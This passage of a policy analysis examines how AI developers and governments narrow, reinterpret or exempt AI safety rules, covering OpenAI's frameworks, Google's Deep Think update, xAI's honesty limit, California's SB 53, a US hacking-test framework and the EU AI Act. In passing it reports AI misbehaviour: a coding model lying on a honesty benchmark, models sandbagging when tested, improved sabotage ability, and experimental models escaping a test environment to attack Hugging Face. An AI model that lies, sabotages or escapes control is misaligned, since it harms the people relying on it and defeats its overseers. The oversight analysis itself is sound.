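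OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document written for Californian and EU rules. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company combines "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources to run, with rigorous "Deep Dives" that it carries out less often. It uses the scalable tests because it now improves its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Small increases in capability can accumulate across these updates. Frequent tests can catch them if OpenAI compares each result with a fixed level and not just with the previous month's score.

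OpenAI's framework also treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a good reason for caution about reusing old results, because a test that can miss abilities in the model it was run on is even weaker evidence about that model's successor.

Google and Anthropic have both changed their rules recently. Anthropic introduced the regular risk reports in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Google's previous framework, version 3.0 from September 2025, was in force when the company updated Deep Think.

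### Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models work on difficult scientific problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

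In its framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for the new Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

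A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. TechInformed reported that the new model scored 77.1% on the same reasoning test. Gallagher infers from this sequence that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, and that the public used this unannounced system for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

Google's own statements offer some support for this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to the company, the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. But "core intelligence" is a marketing phrase that could mean the same trained model or only the same improvements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also describes the new model as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson may have been using the older name loosely. Google is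 known to have given two different answers, and the two releases are known to be closely related. They were plausibly the same model, but that is an inference.

Which model it was matters only partly, because Google's promise depended on performance. A model whose ARC-AGI-2 score rises from 31.1% to 84.6% has improved materially, even if the only change is that it uses more computing power on each answer. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in February* called the update "a major upgrade". Google could fairly reply that ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles and that skill at puzzles does not make a model dangerous. That would be a reason to expect reassuring results from new tests, but under the promise as quoted it was not a reason to skip them.

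If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. Critics could then object only that it published nothing about them that week and that its first answer relied on the old tests. The model card dates the results to February 2026 but does not date the individual tests, so it does not show whether they were run before 12 February.

The card does show how well the old results described the new model. Google ran a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode and found that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which the company considers severe harm possible without extra safeguards. On manipulation, the highest measured effect was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. On machine-learning research tasks, the average score relative to human experts rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task, the model cut a program's running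 time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Its cyber capabilities also increased, although Deep Think mode added nothing to them. It succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently.

The earlier model's results would therefore have been accurate for manipulation but too low in three other areas. If a developer applied the EU rule to these figures, the new model might pass on manipulation but would have trouble passing on loss of control, which covers the ability to improve AI systems. Google DeepMind based the evaluation on its own framework, not that rule.

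Google has a better argument for relying on earlier tests than the one its spokesperson gave. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to create what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. This works if progress between tests is smaller than the buffer, so Google also promises to test after a significant jump in capability. The argument did not apply to cyberattacks, because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for them.

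Google's rule has since become narrower in one respect. Under the earlier wording, as quoted by Gallagher, a material increase in performance was enough to require new evaluations. Since April 2026, such an increase requires them only if Google DeepMind also believes it could undermine the case for release. In a similar dispute today, Google could accept that the improvement was large and still argue that a full assessment was unnecessary.

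### Testing one member of a family thoroughly

Campos uses Anthropic's range of models to explain the purpose of the EU rule. Suppose the company trains Opus, its largest model, together with the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If it can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. Most of the effort goes into Opus, where the testers' time is better spent because it is the model most likely to be dangerous. At the Code's 20 working days per evaluation, testing all three models for four risks would take 240 working days, compared with 80 for Opus alone.

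Tests of a large model are strong evidence for clearing smaller models that are weaker versions of it. They are less convincing for a successor model with different training. METR notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity for real-world harm. Two models can have equal scores because they are equally capable, or because the benchmark is too easy to separate them. A model may also score below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

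The Code is meant to cover these possibilities by having developers consider new scenarios and known differences as well as scores. But developers can only consider scenarios they foresee and differences they know about. Campos, who supports the Code, gives an example of a change that nobody foresaw. Early language models could not learn a new task from examples in a user's message, then suddenly could, which opened new ways to misuse them. A developer comparing two models on the benchmarks of that time could have missed this change.

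The rule lets a developer do without outside evaluators, who are useful partly because they look for things the developer has not thought of. The developer's own evaluations must still include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but the same company chooses the reference model, runs the comparison and benefits from the result. Having outsiders spot-check a few of the models that pass would be a modest improvement.

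No developer is publicly known to have cleared a model with this rule, and the AI Office has not reported any such case, so it is hard to judge how the rule works in practice. METR's template applies the rule, but only for an imaginary company. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses the rule, because a developer that relied on it would send its justification to the AI Office and could then be exempt from publishing even a summary.

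## When a developer decides that its own safety rule does not apply

A developer can also skip a safety requirement by deciding that the rule does not cover the model it wants to release. Nobody grants a waiver, because the developer believes none is needed. This is often clearly correct, as when a rule about imitating voices is not applied to a model that only writes text. But safety frameworks also contain terms without precise definitions, such as "frontier model", and the company that wrote them usually also interprets them, shortly before a launch.

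A company can excuse more systems by interpreting a rule narrowly than by waiving it for one named system. If it decides that a limit does not apply to coding models, it also excuses future coding models, however badly they score. The company may have no record of the decision until someone outside asks why a test or report is missing.

### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Two disputes from 2025 were about publication. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card, because it considered a card due only once a model had left the experimental stage. It published the card about three weeks later.

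Campos complained about the delay in paperwork for this prototype, which was open to the public. A company can reasonably put off paperwork while a few engineers try out a prototype, but calling this one a prototype did not change what people could do with it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. The next day the company published a new version of its Preparedness Framework and promised in the announcement to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The announcement did not define "frontier model", but its list of earlier releases with published findings included o3-mini, a small and cheap model, and Operator and deep research, two products that carry out tasks online. A reader of that list would probably have expected a system card for GPT-4.1 too. OpenAI could fairly answer that it already had more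 capable models, so tests of GPT-4.1 were unlikely to reveal a new danger, but that does not explain why o3-mini needed a report and GPT-4.1 did not. In May the company published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a web page.

Both companies have since changed their practice. A public release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would hardly fit the exception for low-risk releases in Google DeepMind's current framework, so Google would have to assess such a model fully before releasing it. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for Californian and EU rules. It has also published full cards for specialised models, including the coding model at the centre of the 2026 dispute discussed below.

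### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. To distinguish lies from mistakes, MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to say something false.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models in the rule.

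xAI's argument has some merit, because people rarely ask a coding tool about politics or history, and a benchmark built on conversation may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it edits files. But people also rely on a coding model's statements about whether it has fixed a fault or whether the software passed its tests, and an engineer who believes a false one may put broken software into use. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do.

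If MASK was the wrong test for this model, xAI could have run an honesty test designed for coding work and published the result. That would have been a waiver with a compensating measure, limited to one model and open to criticism. Instead, xAI decided that the limit did not apply, which left the model with no honesty limit.

A later general-purpose model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a dishonesty rate if, as the same article states, it was just below the threshold. The margin was only one point, so a repeat of the test might have put the model over the threshold. xAI now has less freedom to set such a limit aside, since Kodama and Chen list the company among the developers that California's law covers and the signatories to the safety chapter of the EU Code.

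### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating requires several things, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues ends that its developer did not intend. If it is also good at hacking and runs on OpenAI's own computers, it might disable monitoring, sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere.

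OpenAI did not have a full set of these safeguards. Its system card for *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes monitoring staff use of the model after the fact, which cannot stop harm as it happens. The company accepted that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks. OpenAI therefore complied with its own safety rule only if the rule did not apply.

OpenAI argued that the rule didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the framework was meant to require these safeguards when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to make that combination dangerous.

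The framework's text can support either side. It presents each risk category in a table, with one column for the harm and another for the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the harm column, where it helps explain how a model good at hacking could undermine OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column contains no such condition. A second table covers abilities that need more research, including long-range autonomy. The "potential response" listed for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is rated High in any main category. OpenAI could argue that this response is meant only for models with long-range autonomy. A critic could reply that OpenAI had set no threshold for autonomy, so the High rating is the only usable trigger.

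The critics have the better reading. Readers would look for OpenAI's promise in the column on safeguards, where the only condition is large-scale internal use. According to Gallagher, the wording seemed unambiguous to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had summarised the rule in the same way, though it added the word "probably". OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant. The harm it described does need both abilities, and people who write rules often leave out a condition that seems obvious to them. But outsiders can't see what a developer intended, so a published commitment is of little use to them unless they can rely on its wording.

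Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and had used proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

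Other results in the same card are mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 practice attacks on simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI itself wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers at a US government centre saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate benchmark of attacks with many stages.
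- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly but had become much better at sabotage when instructed to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability.

OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It had no robust test to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it took that lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about both, the rule would have applied even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

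The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new law. It argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and said it would make the framework's wording more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

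### What California's law changes

Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked bad publicity. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each violation carries a fine of up to one million dollars, depending on its severity. Only the state can enforce this duty. According to the National Law Review, private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation but could not sue.

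The penalty is small for the companies concerned. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in a million dollars in less than half an hour. A company found to have committed several violations would pay more, and an official ruling that it had broken its safety promises might do more damage than the fine.

The law handles the two excuses from 2025 better. A developer must publish a report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. Calling the model experimental makes no difference if outsiders can use it. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company's opinion of where the frontier lies does not decide whether a model is covered. Outsiders will find this definition hard to apply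 because developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model. A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a report, but companies will have to interpret that term, and the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think was about similar wording.

The other two cases depend heavily on what the framework contains. If xAI exceeded a numerical limit in its binding framework today, the state would have a fairly simple case. A case over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder, because a judge would first have to decide what OpenAI's wording meant.

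A developer may also change its framework, including by dropping a rule, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It is unclear whether a system card note about what a rule was always supposed to mean counts as such a change. If it does, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification by that deadline. Otherwise, a company can narrow a rule without following the procedure for amending it.

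No court or regulator has publicly ruled on any of these disputes. The closest test is a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The gap is easier to see from OpenAI's proposal the following month, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security.

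The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, but one of the complaint's allegations is close to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This argument could cover promises that no AI law makes binding, because the misleading statement is itself unlawful. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

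OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was building more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

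The attack does not settle the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved experimental models and the safeguards OpenAI lacked in February might not have prevented it. But the disputed rule was meant for models that could get past the company's own controls, and within half a year some models had done so. KPBS also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

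### Anthropic's binding document and its voluntary one

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher considers this document much thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the older policy, which Anthropic had not put forward as its legal framework.

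In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the promise to pause from that older policy. Suppose a new model reaches a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards are ready. Under the original policy, carrying on would have broken a public promise, and if Anthropic had also made that policy its legal framework, the state could have sought a fine. Now, as Gallagher describes the two documents, carrying on would not in itself violate either. Anthropic must still follow its compliance framework and avoid misleading statements about it, and its current policy commits it to regular risk reports. Outsiders can hold the company to explaining its decisions, but they have much less to cite if they want it to stop.

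Gallagher reports two reasons given by people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so the staff who judged whether a model had crossed it had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

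Karnofsky's reason applies to any strict rule that a company enforces on itself. The more burdensome the rule, the more tempted the company is to find that it does not apply. Removing the burden makes it easier for the company to assess honestly whether the rule applies, but it also means that the assessment has less effect on what the company must do.

OpenAI has divided its promises in much the same way. Its named framework under the Californian law is the Frontier Governance Framework, but the rule at issue in February is in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations and covers internal use only in some cases. Anyone bringing the same complaint about a new model would now have to explain why a rule outside that framework was binding.

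Keeping two documents is defensible. If every detailed promise could lead to a fine, lawyers would advise making fewer of them, and the public would learn less about how a company manages risk. But readers may mistakenly think the stricter document is the binding one.

### Who should interpret the rules

Gallagher mainly objects that AI companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, with no independent body to settle disputes before a model ships. Policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The four releases fit Gallagher's complaint, since each company interpreted its rules in a way that let it launch when it wanted to.

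These cases are not a fair sample, because watchdogs publicise loose readings of a rule, while a company that reads one strictly and delays a launch may attract no attention. OpenAI, for example, read its rule strictly when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High despite being unsure, and that decision created the obligation the company then disputed.

The usual reply to the complaint is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, says SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing technical standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define good ones. xAI's limit lends this some support. It is based on a single benchmark, which may suit a chatbot but fit a coding tool badly, and it would have been much harder to correct if a legislature had written it.

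But Ball's argument is about who should write the rules and how easily they should change. It does not justify a developer deciding, just before a launch, that a rule still in force means less than it appears to. xAI's limit was only a week old when the company set it aside, so there had been little time for it to become outdated. OpenAI claimed that its rule was unclear, not that it was outdated. A company that thinks a rule is wrong can amend it before the release and give its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than adopting a plan of the company's own choice, being honest about it and changing it when necessary.

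A company that is free to amend its framework could revise it before every difficult launch and never break it, so an outside auditor would find nothing wrong. Gallagher expects the same result from an audit of Anthropic's compliance framework, because it is easy to follow. The article's suggested model is financial accounting in the United States, where a non-profit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and competing private bodies, licensed by the government, would work out the technical methods.

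Such bodies could update their rules faster than a legislature, which would answer most of Ball's objection. They would also have no launch date to protect when interpreting those rules. No such body exists yet for AI, and one might struggle to find experts who know the most advanced models well but are independent of the companies that make them.

California could meanwhile take the simpler step of requiring developers to publish, some weeks before a release, any interpretation they rely on to do without a safeguard. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily when it described the gap in its safeguards in the system card, which is largely how its critics knew about it. But it published the card with the model, too late for anyone to object before the launch.

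## Exemptions for whole classes of AI systems

A government's exemption for a class of systems reaches further than one developer's narrow reading of its own safety rule, because every company in the market can make a similar judgement about its own systems. Companies do not have to apply for the exemption, which might cover models that anyone can download or software that does a narrow clerical task. By contrast, an authority must approve each request under the EU's temporary derogation or US regulators' exemptions for particular vehicles.

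A class exemption rarely names a version, a user or an end date, because no official reviews the individual systems. Its limits come almost entirely from how the rule defines the class and how it treats an exempt system that changes. A company may claim an exemption that never covered its product, or claim one correctly at launch and later lose it without noticing, through an update or a new kind of customer.

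Some definitions make mistakes easier to spot than others. An outsider can check in minutes whether a model's weights are available to download. But deciding whether software "materially influences" a hiring decision takes judgement, and the company and its customers hold most of the evidence.

### The US testing framework and open-weight models

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation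 is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions as a basis for mandatory licensing.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, but the framework that puts it into practice does. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They went through it with leading companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework therefore excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter.

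The reports differ slightly on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar (2026) describes an exemption for American models in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* includes Chinese ones. Both can be right, since Ramkumar also reports that the framework covers only closed models from US companies.

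An exemption can matter even when a programme is voluntary and companies can stay out of it. Ramkumar reports that industry executives think it would be risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Companies that take part must also keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the 30 days, and their own employees can make only limited use of it. Developers of open models avoid these restrictions.

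#### Why the framework leaves open models out

Tech Brew noted that the White House had not commented on the exclusion and suggested two likely reasons for it. The first is that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a government review of those safeguards would achieve little. The second is that the exclusion might encourage American companies to build more open models and compete with cheap Chinese ones. Consistent with the second reason, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that week that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Technology companies had been asking for such support, and a letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem rather than on any single frontier model.

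The point about safeguards is weaker than it looks, because the framework's tests measure hacking ability, which remains after someone removes the safeguards. A test result arguably matters more for an open model, since the developer of a closed one can block a user or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The order also provides for trusted partners to get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, and they would have more reason to want it if the model were about to become permanently available to attackers.

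A better argument is that open models have usually been less capable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models do not yet match the top American products. If an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability only after several closed models have gone through government testing, defenders have already had some warning. This argument holds only while the gap lasts, and Nolan describes the latest Chinese releases as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier.

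A voluntary American programme could also do little about those releases. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the programme was never going to be the right tool for the leading models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Including open models would mainly have made more work for American developers, who would then compete against Chinese companies that had not taken part.

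But even the American developers may not benefit from the exemption. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration probably did not intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

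#### What makes a model "open" before its release?

The definition is hard to apply because the review takes place before release. Every model is closed at that point, since its developer has not yet published the weights. Whether a model belongs to the exempt class in those 30 days therefore depends on what its developer plans to do.

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a new model in October and so does not offer it for review. In late September, a large customer offers to pay for exclusive access, and the company decides to sell the model as a closed service instead. The model is the same, but the reason for leaving it out of review no longer applies, and a 30-day review would now delay the launch. A sensible rule would start the 30 days when the plan changes, but no account of the framework mentions one. According to Axios, the framework does state that nothing in it should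 restrict open models "once they've been released", but that does not address models that have yet to be released.

Companies often publish a smaller version of a model and keep a larger one for paying customers. The exemption should then cover only the version that people can download.

#### What counts as state of the art?

Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. They thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, but that SpaceX and Meta might not.

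The doubt is partly about whether the standard rises as the best models improve. Suppose the best closed model scores 70 on the classified hacking test this year and the best one scores 90 next year. A company then finishes a closed model that scores 70. This model is no longer state of the art in the ordinary sense, but it can break into the same systems as the model that caused alarm a year earlier. The order refers to a threshold, which suggests a fixed level that the new model would still reach. The briefings suggest a comparison with the leading models, which would exempt it. A relative standard would keep the programme small, but it would exempt increasingly dangerous models as the leaders improved.

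A developer cannot tell from the rules whether its model meets the threshold. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". Companies can ask about a particular model, and the NSA's director can give an authoritative answer, which is an advantage over most class exemptions. But a company will ask only if it suspects that its model might qualify, and the companies that were not invited to the White House had the least information for judging that.

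A good reason to keep the test questions secret is that a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that reason in an interview for Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, but saw no reason to hide how the programme works. The administration's defenders cite national security and note that the document is still changing.

#### The framework since August

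According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an initially exempt open model might also face review after a leap in capability. If so, the exemption has a capability limit that is missing from its published description.

Several parties asked to see the rules. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter asked the administration to explain within 30 days what public standards it used to decide which models pose a risk. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request. On 9 September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the president to publish the framework. The White House had still not published it the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework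 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In November, officials discussed the pre-release tests again at a meeting of the president's AI task force, and participation was still voluntary, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. Its account of the meeting mentions no change for open models. US officials had not restricted Chinese open models by other means either, though The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that they were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of these models.

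A separate voluntary accord may reach some of the companies that the framework leaves out. Its signatories include Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. On 3 December the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Nothing announced so far commits the auditor to testing open models before their release.

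### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists eight areas in which AI can do serious harm to people's safety or rights, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. A system for one of the listed uses normally counts as "high-risk". Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, arrange human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude that a system for a listed use is not high-risk.

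To qualify, the system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that shows a school where a teacher's marks differ from that teacher's usual pattern.
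- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents that an official will read.

These conditions serve a broader requirement that the system not pose a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A provider therefore can't claim the exemption for a "preparatory" task that largely determines what the person decides. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. This excludes many of the products that companies would most like to exempt, because most recruitment and credit software is designed to evaluate people.

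Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for example, software that only sorts job applications into set categories, without judging them, may qualify, but not if it scores or ranks the applicants. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, points out that the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

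Under the draft, a provider cannot split one product into harmless-looking parts and exempt each of them. Cuatrecasas explains that if the joint output of a larger system materially influences a decision about someone, none of its parts can use the exemption. This includes systems of AI agents that pass work to one another. Gowling WLG, another law firm, concludes that companies have to assess such systems from end to end.

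#### How a system can leave the class

A hypothetical product sorts a bakery chain's applications by the job and town each applicant chose. The provider records that this is a narrow procedural task and puts the product on the market. A year later, an update moves applicants with bakery experience to the top of each list. Managers with forty applications and half an hour to read them will mostly read the top ten. The software now evaluates applicants and influences who gets an interview, so the provider can no longer use the exemption, even though it still advertises the product as a sorting tool.

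The wrong claim could also come from a customer. If the provider never added the ranking but one bakery connected the sorter to a separate scoring tool, the combination would influence decisions in a way the provider had not assessed. Under the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing an existing system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider's assessment could still be correct for the product it sold but would not apply to the bakery's use of it.

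#### Documents, registration and the power to overrule

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to the national authorities if they ask. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to think the provider got the classification wrong can evaluate the system. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the full requirements and can have the system withdrawn if the provider doesn't comply. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements also faces a fine.

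The provider first decides whether its system is exempt, and the authority may revisit that decision later. This is much faster than prior approval, and honest mistakes have little consequence for the provider. But people may apply for jobs or loans through a misclassified system for months before anyone examines it.

The register lets officials look for suspicious classifications without first having to discover that a system exists. For example, they might notice a provider that describes a tool for choosing tenants as "preparatory". However, the register includes only systems whose providers acknowledge that they fall within one of the eight listed areas, so a company that wrongly believes its product is outside those areas has no reason to register it.

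#### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since late July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave these dates when they were still a proposal, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text moved the rules to those years. No provider has yet had to defend an Article 6(3) assessment before an authority that could overrule it.

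The Commission proposed dropping the duty to register these exempt systems. Parliament and the member states kept it, but providers have to submit less information, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Providers must still document the assessment. This was a reasonable compromise if officials can still tell from the shorter entry what the system does. If they can't, authorities will have to request the full document for every unclear entry, and they are unlikely to have the staff for many requests.

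The amendments also created a class exemption. Lewis Silkin reports that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in products covered by the Machinery Regulation, though the Commission can impose AI safety requirements under that regulation instead. Until it does, makers of these products have fewer AI rules to follow.

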